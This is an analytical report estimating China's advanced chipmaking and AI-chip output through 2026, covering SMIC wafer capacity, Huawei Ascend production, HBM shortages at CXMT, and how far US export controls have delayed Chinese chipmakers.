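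Estimates for individual factories take more investigation. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) used satellite photographs, corporate ownership records and toolmakers' accounts to trace a network of factories linked to Huawei. Photographs can show roughly how big a building is, but not how many machines are inside. For example, Fujian Jinhua, the DRAM maker that lost its American engineers in 2018, has room to produce 120,000 wafers a month at its main site, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected to have equipment for only half of that by the end of 2026.

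It can be hard to say which factory a machine belongs to. An overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's buildings, according to Patel and colleagues. One building was on the Entity List for making advanced chips, while the other could import many machines because it officially made mature chips. Counting only the first building's machines could underestimate SMIC's advanced capacity, while counting both buildings' machines could overestimate it.

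SemiAnalysis's forecasts for SMIC leave out Huawei's own network. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. IAPS estimates that a new factory needs $7–16 billion of equipment, so $7.3 billion would equip one factory at most. Some of the money went to memory makers such as Swaysure, and SemiAnalysis says Huawei buys some machines to copy them.

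The toolmakers' records support the claim that the network spent heavily. Swaysure, Pensun and Si'En Qingdao were each among the 30 biggest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. There is much less evidence that these factories make many advanced chips. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis cited reports that Huawei's factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. But five months later, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which summarized Nikkei's reporting, described PengXinWei, one of the main factories, as a base for research and pilot production. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still only aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

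Published figures for China's advanced capacity also disagree, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What counts as advanced | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) | Logic at 16 or 14 nm and below | "Limited expansion" since 2020 |
| Patel and colleagues (2025) | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 (forecast) |
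| TrendForce, citing Nikkei (2026) | China's output at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm | Fewer than 20,000 wafers |

The committee's finding and SemiAnalysis's could both be right if SMIC converted 14 nm production lines to 7 nm, which would raise 7 nm capacity without adding much to the broader total. The gap between 45,000 and 20,000 is harder to explain. SemiAnalysis estimates what SMIC's machines could process, whereas Nikkei's sources seem to mean what factories produce, and a new production line can take many months to fill. SMIC may also have expanded more slowly than SemiAnalysis expected. A safe estimate is that China could process between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below during 2026, plus some capacity at Huawei's factories that nobody has measured well.

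### The Chinese targets

Nikkei's sources said in February 2026 that China wanted to reach 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, and some said the government hoped to add another 500,000 by 2030. TrendForce, in its summary, did not specify whether these figures are monthly, but the industry usually counts wafers per month.

The first target is ambitious but not absurd. SemiAnalysis forecasts 80,000 wafers a month for SMIC alone in 2027, and factories belonging to Huawei or Hua Hong could supply some of the rest. To reach the target, China would have to roughly double its capacity if it started at 45,000 wafers a month, but increase it fivefold if it started below 20,000.

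The second target is of another order. The table shows how many immersion scanners each level would require, at 50 passes per wafer.

| Advanced wafers per month | Scanners at the theoretical ceiling | Scanners at 60% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 (SMIC, forecast for end of 2025) | 11 | 19 |
| 60,000 (SMIC, forecast for 2026) | 15 | 25 |
| 80,000 (SMIC, forecast for 2027) | 20 | 33 |
| 100,000 (first target) | 25 | 42 |
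| 600,000 (both targets together) | 150 | 250 |

China has enough scanners for the first target, even if it diverts none from memory chip production. For both targets together, it would need nearly three-quarters of all the immersion scanners ASML has delivered to it. Denser processes take more passes per wafer, and at 70 passes the requirement rises to 350 scanners, slightly more than the whole fleet.

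China could meet that requirement if it kept buying at the rate of 2024 and 2025, since four more years would bring roughly 360 scanners. ASML told analysts it intends to increase its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, so supply would not prevent this. Under a ban, China would have to take scanners from mature-chip and memory production or build its own. A ban on new scanners would therefore do much more to prevent the expansion planned for 2030 than to reduce what SMIC makes in 2027.

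## From wafers to finished AI chips

A processed wafer needs several more steps to become finished AI chips, including packaging, which joins the working dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Low yield or a shortage of memory or packaging capacity can limit production, so wafer capacity gives only an upper limit on the number of finished chips. In 2026 memory was Huawei's scarcest input. Stocks of foreign parts had hidden much of that shortage, but those stocks were running out.

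### A year of Ascend production

Inside an AI chip's package, the dies that calculate sit beside stacks of memory on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires. A packaging company needs the right number of both, and some packages fail during assembly:

finished chips = the lower of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, new in 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. For each chip, the table shows a year of production at 10,000 wafers a month. It uses the defect density assumed in the earlier yield example, 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and Epoch's assumption that 80% of packages work.

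| Step | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Working dies per wafer | 21 | 64 |
| Pairs of dies from 120,000 wafers | 1.3 million | 3.9 million |
| HBM stacks needed for those pairs | 10 million | 15 million |
| Finished chips, if memory is plentiful | 1.0 million | 3.1 million |
| Computing power, in Nvidia H100s | 0.8 million | 1.6 million |

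The last row converts chips into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip on sale since 2022. Epoch's figures imply that a 910C has about 0.8 of an H100's peak performance and a 950 about 0.5. The 950 is weaker, but its dies are smaller and a much larger share of them work, so the same wafers produce twice as much computing power when used for 950s as for 910Cs.

Memory is a much tighter limit than wafers. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight, so 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 packages, of which 200,000 would work. Huawei would need fewer than 2,000 wafers a month to supply the dies. The other 8,000 wafers a month would not increase output until Huawei found more memory.

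The same arithmetic can reveal mistakes in published figures. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies per month. But only about 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers hold about 1.6 million dies. At a 26% yield, about 430,000 of those would work, which amounts to millions per year rather than per month.

### Why the counts for 2025 disagree

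The 910C has two dies and the older 910B has one, so a count of dies can be nearly twice a count of chips. Some published figures for 2025 count dies and others count chips, and they also differ in which products they include.

McGuire, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations and favours strict controls, collects several estimates of China's AI chip production in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues put the total at 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs, and consider the Commerce Department's figure far too low. Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

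The 805,000 chips contain about 1.46 million dies (653,000 × 2 + 152,000). This is probably the source of the figure of up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 that McGuire attributes to the same research firm, SemiAnalysis. He also says the firm expected the memory shortage to limit finished chips to 200,000–300,000. That range doesn't match SemiAnalysis's published count for 2025 but resembles its forecast for 2026, so he may have used an earlier estimate or the wrong year.

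The highest estimate is four times the lowest, and confusing dies with chips can explain a factor of two at most. The estimates may also differ because an official who estimated what Chinese factories could make would have left out the dies Huawei already had from Taiwan.

### The stocks from Taiwan and South Korea

American rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. Huawei got round them by ordering through Sophgo, another Chinese company, which bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way.

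Those dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Together these chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, and making them would have taken at most 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies, and McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues instead expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If they are right, Huawei ended the year with more than two million spare dies that it had no memory for.

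The memory came mainly from Samsung. The Commerce Department announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024, and companies had until 31 December to comply. By SemiAnalysis's count, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in December. It supplied 11.4 million in all, and other sources brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei had since made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which used 7.6 million stacks after allowing for failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used some smuggled memory in 2025 instead of drawing on the stockpile. It expects Huawei to use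 up the stockpile during 2026.

These stocks make output a misleading measure of how well the restrictions work. Ascend shipments rose by nearly 60% in 2025, the first full year of the HBM controls. The rise depended on parts that Huawei had bought before the controls took effect, so it does not show that the policy failed. Shipments could also fall in 2027 because of the 2024 rules, even if Chinese factories are making more than ever.

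Both stockpiles also came under controls on chips and foundry services, not on chipmaking equipment. The equipment restrictions affect how quickly SMIC and CXMT can replace what Huawei used to get from TSMC and Samsung.

### Making high-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack is usually eight or twelve DRAM dies high. Thousands of vertical connections carry data between the dies, which lets the stack deliver data to the processor much faster than separate memory chips on a circuit board can.

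A memory maker first produces DRAM wafers in the usual way. An etching machine then cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and other machines line the holes and fill them with copper to form columns called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The manufacturer glues the wafer to a stiff carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres (roughly the thickness of a hair) and cuts it into dies. A bonding machine stacks the dies on a base die and joins their connections, normally by pressing tiny bumps of solder together under heat. Hybrid bonding, a newer method, joins copper pads directly and allows many more connections in the same area.

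The table shows which of these tools China has trouble buying. It is based mainly on a list that Epoch AI compiled for stacking chips in general, and most of the steps are the same for HBM.

| Step | Main suppliers | Restricted for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Lining and filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
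| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Accretech | Slightly |
| Attaching carriers and cutting out dies | DISCO, EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | No |
| Solder bonding | Hanmi | Advanced models for HBM3 |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi, EV Group, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The row on Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker, comes from Patel and colleagues, who do not think the restriction matters much, because a factory can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost. They say CXMT could still buy leading machines for making TSVs from Japanese suppliers, which seems to conflict with Epoch's view that export controls cover filling the holes. Either way, the most important gap in the controls is Japanese supply, and the MATCH Act's countrywide ban would close it. But CXMT has a stockpile of equipment from 2024, and controls on CXMT alone would miss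 Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu, which Patel and colleagues say are learning to do the TSV and stacking work themselves.

### Where CXMT stands

CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times what it was a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Nearly all of that revenue must have come from ordinary DRAM, which has been in short supply worldwide since 2025.

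HBM is much harder for CXMT to make. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that earned most of the industry's HBM revenue in mid-2026. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on 28 October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Its yield was 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. One of Reuters' two unnamed sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation.

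A stack's yield is lower than the success rate of its individual layers, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If losses were spread evenly across eight layers, a 25% yield would mean that each layer succeeds 84% of the time, and a 70% yield would mean 96%. If CXMT raised its success rate per layer from 84% to 90%, its yield would rise from 25% to 43%. Real losses are not so evenly spread, but the calculation shows why HBM yields can improve quickly once engineers find the main faults. CXMT has already sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise the yield, according to Reuters.

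Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. ("Risk production" means making chips before the process is fully proven.) By then the leading memory makers will be selling the next generation, HBM4. Samsung was already expanding its HBM4 sales in July 2026.

Ordinary DRAM currently sells at very good prices, which may also slow CXMT's move to HBM. Every wafer it uses for HBM, at a 25% yield, is one it can't use for ordinary DRAM, so it has little commercial reason to hurry, though the government could tell it to make HBM anyway.

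Huawei is also designing its own memory. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, relays a Bloomberg report that at a conference in February 2027 the company will present a memory stack with a connection twice as wide as HBM4's. A conference paper can show that a design works, but not that it can be manufactured in the millions.

### Why memory is the limit in 2026

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity for Ascend dies. They forecast that China could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory to match all its advanced logic capacity, but no more than 300,000 using CXMT's memory. The 5 million figure is an extreme case because, at the yields in the table above, it would take about 50,000 of the 60,000 wafers a month that they expected SMIC to process, leaving very little capacity for phone chips.

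A realistic calculation still suggests that dies are less scarce than memory. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, about 430,000 of them 910Cs and the rest 950s. If SMIC made every die, these chips would take roughly 7,700 wafers a month, and 50 million phone chips a year would take another 12,000. SMIC can easily supply the total of about 20,000 wafers a month if its capacity is 60,000. If its capacity is only 20,000, as the lowest estimates imply, or if its defect density is much worse than 0.2, dies could be nearly as scarce as memory.

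Recent price rises support the memory explanation. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and others had raised their prices sharply because of the cost of HBM. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That was 20–50% more than two months earlier, and nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. At the new price, the B300 gives about 6 times as much.

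In November, Stan (2026) relayed a report in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. A company short of dies would have no reason to do this. Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that HBM is scarcer than dies. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

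The 950 shows that both constraints are real. Huawei cut the area of its dies by 40%, probably because it expected SMIC's yield on large dies to be poor. McGuire takes the resulting drop in performance as a sign that SMIC was struggling. Huawei also designed one version, the 950PR, to work without HBM. It probably uses a type of DRAM closer to phone memory, which CXMT makes in large quantities.

The 950PR holds as much data as a 910C but can move it only half as fast. Huawei therefore sells it for "prefill", the stage in which an AI model processes a user's request. Prefill requires a lot of calculation for each piece of data. Producing the answer word by word suits chips with HBM, because the chip must constantly reread the model's data. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, which is the main reason their forecast of falling Ascend production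 in 2026 now looks wrong.

### What Huawei made in 2026

Huawei does not publish its Ascend production. The closest thing to a reported total comes from a Wall Street Journal article, cited by Epoch AI, which said the company expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. Epoch reaches the same number by adding up sources of memory. The table gives Epoch's central estimates and the computing power calculated from its figures for each chip.

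| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese-made, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Old stock of foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips that use foreign memory make up a third of the total and over 40% of the computing power. Once the stock of that memory runs out, Huawei will have to replace the equivalent of 340,000 H100s a year to keep its output from falling.

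The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks too optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that, as late as 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Epoch AI itself assumes a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so HBM3E that CXMT started in November could not reach customers before April 2027. Without any of the 240,000 chips, Huawei's computing output for 2026 would be 14% lower than estimated. That is a modest change for one year, but it would also cast doubt on Epoch's forecasts for Chinese memory in 2027 and 2028.

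Epoch admits that the smuggling estimate is the weakest number in the table. Epoch based it on unusual revenue increases at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly shipped HBM to China attached to useless processors. Patel and colleagues, who exposed the scheme, believed in 2025 that it had stopped, but Stan describes smugglers still using decoy processors in late 2026.

### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

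The best-known estimates, from McGuire, put Huawei's computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are his high case, though people often quote them as his forecast. He chose that case to show that Huawei would be far behind even on generous assumptions. His central case has half as many Huawei chips.

| Estimate | Huawei's chips | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's share of computing power |
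|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 0.8 million in 2025, 2 million in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 4.5 million, 6.75 million, 10.1 million | 5%, 4%, 2% |
| McGuire, central case | 0.4 million, 1 million, 2 million | As above | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million in 2026 | 5.9 million | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 0.24 million in 2026 | 5.9 million | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

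McGuire multiplies each chip's performance, taken from the companies' published plans, by an assumed number of chips. He doesn't calculate whether Huawei could get the memory for those chips, so his Huawei figures for 2027 could be much too high. His estimate of Huawei's share could also be too low, because the share falls so steeply only if Nvidia's new chips arrive on time. Epoch AI notes reports that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra systems, once due in 2027, have slipped to 2028, and a delay like that would raise Huawei's share even if Huawei made no more chips.

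Epoch instead estimates chip output from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its Chinese-only forecast uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the output at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million.

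That forecast would be too high if CXMT's yield stayed near 25%, and too low if Huawei kept finding memory elsewhere. It leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Epoch's own count for 2026. "About 1%" is therefore the share Huawei could reach with Chinese HBM alone, and its real share will probably be higher. But smuggling could not raise it much. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

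A third estimate, IAPS's 1–2% for 2026, compares all Chinese AI chips with those of all American companies, including Google and AMD. Including the other American companies makes the percentage lower than in a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, though including Huawei's Chinese rivals partly offsets this. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese AI computing production. If Nvidia accounted for 60% of American production (an illustrative figure), Epoch's 3.8% for Huawei relative to Nvidia would become 2.9% for China relative to the United States. The remaining gap between 2.9% and 1–2% is small compared with the uncertainty about memory.

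All these shares use theoretical peak performance, which probably overstates Huawei's share. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that a 910C achieves about 60% of an H100's performance in practice, whereas Epoch's method puts the figure at nearly 80%. Huawei's share is higher on other measures, such as how fast the chips can move data to and from memory, which often limits how quickly they can answer users. On that measure, Epoch puts Huawei's output with Chinese HBM at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

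### When memory stops being the main problem

Epoch AI splits the gap in total computing power between Nvidia and a Huawei that relies on Chinese HBM into two parts. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a total gap of almost 200-fold. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as CXMT expands, but the gap in computing per gigabyte to widen to 9-fold, which would leave a total gap of about 100-fold.

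The limit therefore begins to shift in 2028 from the amount of memory to the performance of each chip. Epoch still treats HBM, rather than logic wafers, as the limit on the number of Ascend chips through 2028. But Huawei's dies will be weaker because SMIC, without EUV, can fit only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC can. Huawei could compensate by putting more silicon in each package, but Epoch warns that this could make SMIC's wafer output the bottleneck. The lithography restrictions would then reduce Huawei's computing power, an effect that the memory shortage currently masks.

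A slower expansion at CXMT would push this date back. A large supply of smuggled memory, or a good design that used cheaper DRAM, would bring it forward.

### Cambricon and the other designers

Cambricon, a Beijing company, is the most prominent of Huawei's Chinese rivals. Its revenue roughly doubled from a year earlier to 9.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to 郑 (2026), *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. Third-quarter sales still missed expectations as chip supply tightened, according to Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*.

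In October investors asked about a rumour that Cambricon would ship more than a million chips in 2027. Its chairman, Chen Tianshi, replied that the company had never given them such a figure and that he would not disclose shipments, according to 每日经济新闻's *明年芯片出货超100万颗* (2026). Cambricon's revenue targets can't confirm or rule out the rumour without a price per chip. The company aims for 13.5 billion yuan in 2026 and at least 100 billion over the three years to 2028, which leaves at least 86.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 together. A million chips would bring in 100 billion yuan at 100,000 yuan each, which is more than that two-year figure, but only 40 billion at 40,000 yuan each, which would fit within it.

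Cambricon's inventory is equally ambiguous. It more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026 to 11.7 billion yuan, exceeding the company's sales in those nine months. It could consist of dies waiting for memory, or of memory and other parts bought early for fear of a shortage. Chen said only that the company buys according to orders and expected demand, and that some of its strategic stock of raw materials had aged enough to lose value.

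Chip output is no easier to estimate from the other companies' accounts. Hygon had revenue of 15 billion yuan in the same nine months, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026), but it also sells general-purpose processors. MetaX, a smaller AI chip company, expected revenue of 2.5–3.1 billion yuan. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also increasing production of their own designs.

Adding these companies' plans to Huawei's would overstate China's future output, because they all need HBM and most of them can legally buy it only from CXMT and XMC. If Cambricon secures a larger share of CXMT's stacks, Huawei gets fewer. More designers can change who makes China's AI chips and how well they use the memory, but they can't do much to increase total output while HBM limits production.

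## How much of the shortfall the restrictions caused

Huawei's AI chips have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, but the restrictions caused only part of that gap. Every estimate of their effect depends on an assumption about what China would have made without them, which nobody can observe.

The fair baseline for judging the restrictions is the milder rules of early 2018, under which Chinese factories could follow a few years behind, not free trade, because the United States was limiting sales of machines to China long before 2018. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that an American policy review in 2002 explicitly reserved advanced equipment for allies and let older equipment go to China. Under the early 2018 rules, SMIC would probably have received its EUV scanner. James Lewis of CSIS says in The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point*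 (2021), "Left to their own devices, the Dutch would have approved the license."

### When TSMC and SMIC reached each generation

If the restrictions slowed SMIC, it should have fallen further behind TSMC after they began. TSMC (2011) reported volume production at 28 nm in October of that year. DiskMFR's *TSMC Process Technologies*, a vendor's guide, dates 16 nm to 2015, and TSMC's annual report for 2020 puts the start of 7 nm production in April 2018. SMIC announced that 14 nm, its equivalent of TSMC's 16 nm, had entered mass production and brought in 1% of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2019.

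| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | October 2011 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm, first version | April 2018 | By 2022 (N+1) | About 4 years |
| 7 nm, in a phone | 2018 | August 2023 (N+2) | About 5 years |
| Improved 7 nm (TSMC's N6) | 2020 | Late 2025 (N+3) | 5 years or more |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not by December 2026 | At least 6 years |
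| 3 nm | 2022 | Not by December 2026 | At least 4 years |

SMIC was about four years behind at both generations it reached before the restrictions could affect it much. It was still about four years behind with its first 7 nm chip, a bitcoin-mining processor. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* places that chip two years after SMIC's 14 nm process. We should expect the lag to have stayed the same, because the rules at the time still let SMIC buy most of the machines it needed for 7 nm.

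SMIC then fell further behind. If it had stayed four years behind TSMC, it would have matched TSMC's 2020 technology in 2024. Its N+3 process, which is a little denser than TSMC's N6 and clearly less dense than N5, arrived in late 2025, one to two years later than that schedule. A full 5 nm process is already at least two years late. The comparison suggests that the restrictions have delayed SMIC's technology by one to three years so far, and the delay at 5 nm is still growing.

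The range could be wrong in either direction. The four-year baseline rests on only two generations. SMIC might have fallen behind anyway, since some companies that faced no restrictions also gave up on smaller nodes. UMC stopped at 14 nm, and GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018. But SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm in about two years, whereas TSMC took nearly three to go from 16 nm to 7 nm. At that pace, and with EUV, SMIC might have reached 5 nm in 2023 or 2024.

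The dates also aren't quite comparable, because TSMC's mark the start of volume production, while SMIC's dates for 7 nm and later nodes mark the first product that outsiders could buy and cut open. SMIC's first 7 nm product was a bitcoin miner, which is an easy chip to start with because it repeats one small circuit many times. The dates also don't show how many chips SMIC could make, and the restrictions may have had a larger effect on that.

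### Why other estimates of the lag differ

In his testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) measures China's lag in chipmaking generations rather than years. He says China was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind in November 2025, and takes this as evidence that the controls widened the gap. His count is correct but depends heavily on the dates he chose. The gap was still two generations (5 nm and 3 nm) a few months before he testified, because TSMC didn't begin volume production at 2 nm until the last quarter of 2025. In early 2019, before SMIC's 14 nm process was ready, the gap was at least three generations (16, 10 and 7 nm). Years are a better measure because they don't jump whenever one company starts a new process.

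McGuire's other figure is more useful because it accounts for volume. He says the most advanced node at which China can make as many chips as it wants is five generations behind. SMIC's first few phone chips did little to change that figure.

Estimates in years disagree as well. KrASIA's *China's chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows* bases its three-year figure on the performance of finished phone chips, which also depends on Huawei's designers. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* gets five years by comparing when SMIC and TSMC introduced their 7 nm processes. It also reports a Taiwanese official's view that the gap may exceed ten years, given TSMC's continuing progress. These estimates all include the roughly four-year lag that existed before the restrictions.

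### Four restrictions, four effects

The equipment rules were one of at least four restrictions that affected China's supply of advanced chips after 2018, and the restrictions acted at different points in the supply chain.

| Restriction | What China lost | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of EUV, 2019 | The only scanner that prints the finest lines in one exposure | Little at 7 nm; most of the delay at 5 nm and below |
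| Other equipment rules, mainly 2020–2024 | Many American machines, parts and engineers; the newest immersion scanners | Fewer wafers, lower yield and higher cost, by unknown amounts |
| Huawei's loss of TSMC, 2020 | The world's best foundry | Huawei's phone and AI chips, almost at once |
| Ban on HBM, December 2024 | Samsung's memory | The number of AI chips from 2026, once stocks ran down |

Of the restrictions' effects, Huawei's loss of TSMC is the easiest to see. Huawei was selling phones with 7 nm chips from TSMC in 2018, as CSIS notes, and with 5 nm chips in 2020. That year the United States barred foundries that use American technology from making Huawei's designs. Huawei returned in 2023 with a 7 nm chip from SMIC, the same generation it had used five years earlier. This setback would have happened even if SMIC had been free to buy every machine except EUV, though people often cite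 it as a success for the equipment controls. The foundry rule also helped SMIC by giving it a rich customer that had no other foundry to use.

The effects of the restrictions can't be added together, because advanced chips need several inputs at once. Suppose SMIC could supply dies for 6 million AI chips a year without the equipment rules and for 3 million with them. Suppose also that China could buy enough foreign memory for 6 million chips a year without the memory ban, but can find enough for only 1 million with it. With both restrictions in force, China makes 1 million chips a year. Lifting the equipment rules alone adds nothing, because memory is still short. Lifting the memory ban alone raises output to 3 million, and lifting both raises it to 6 million. The equipment rules therefore reduce China's output by either zero or 3 million chips a year, depending on whether the memory ban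 is also in force.

These numbers are invented, but the situation in 2026 was similar. Memory limited the number of Ascend chips, and SMIC probably had wafers to spare. The HBM ban therefore explains most of the shortage of chips that year, while the lack of EUV explains much of each chip's weak performance. Any effect of the other equipment restrictions on AI chip output is harder to detect. They might have mattered more by holding back CXMT's own HBM, but CXMT was far behind SK Hynix well before January 2025, and it had access to American machines until then, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026).

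The restrictions may have raised China's capacity for a time, because fear of a ban clearly led Chinese chipmakers to buy equipment earlier. McGuire says China bought 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, compared with 90 in 2024, though some of that increase went to new factories for mature chips. Allen's CSIS paper reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. If China had expected to be able to keep buying scanners indefinitely, it would have had less reason to own so many by 2025.

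### The fall in Chinese output in 2022 and 2023

Some writers don't make the comparison. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Circuit* says China's chip industry "has taken a serious blow" since the October 2022 rules, and its first evidence is a 17% fall in Chinese chip output in early 2023. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* similarly says output fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls".

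The timing of the rules doesn't fit the 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022. They came out on 7 October, so they were in force for less than three months of the year. To cause the whole fall, they would have had to cut fourth-quarter output by almost 40%. In August, two months before the rules, output was already about 25% lower than a year earlier.

The early 2023 figure is hard to attribute to the restrictions because chipmakers everywhere were cutting production at the time. People had bought large numbers of phones and computers during the pandemic, and demand then fell. Worldwide chip sales in the first quarter of 2023 were about a fifth lower than a year before. In addition, most of the chips in China's official statistics are mature ones, so a ban that halved the country's output of 7 nm processors would hardly change the total.

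China's share of world output is a better test of the controls than its output alone, because a worldwide slump lowers both Chinese and world output. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found only modest dips in that share after the rules of 2022 and 2023, and a rise of up to 18 percentage points during 2023. They attribute the rise to new factories that China had planned years before. The rise does not prove that the controls failed, because a boom in mature chips can hide a shortage of advanced ones.

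### What studies of affected companies found

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of restrictions by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones, before and after a rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a slump in demand. It works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule.

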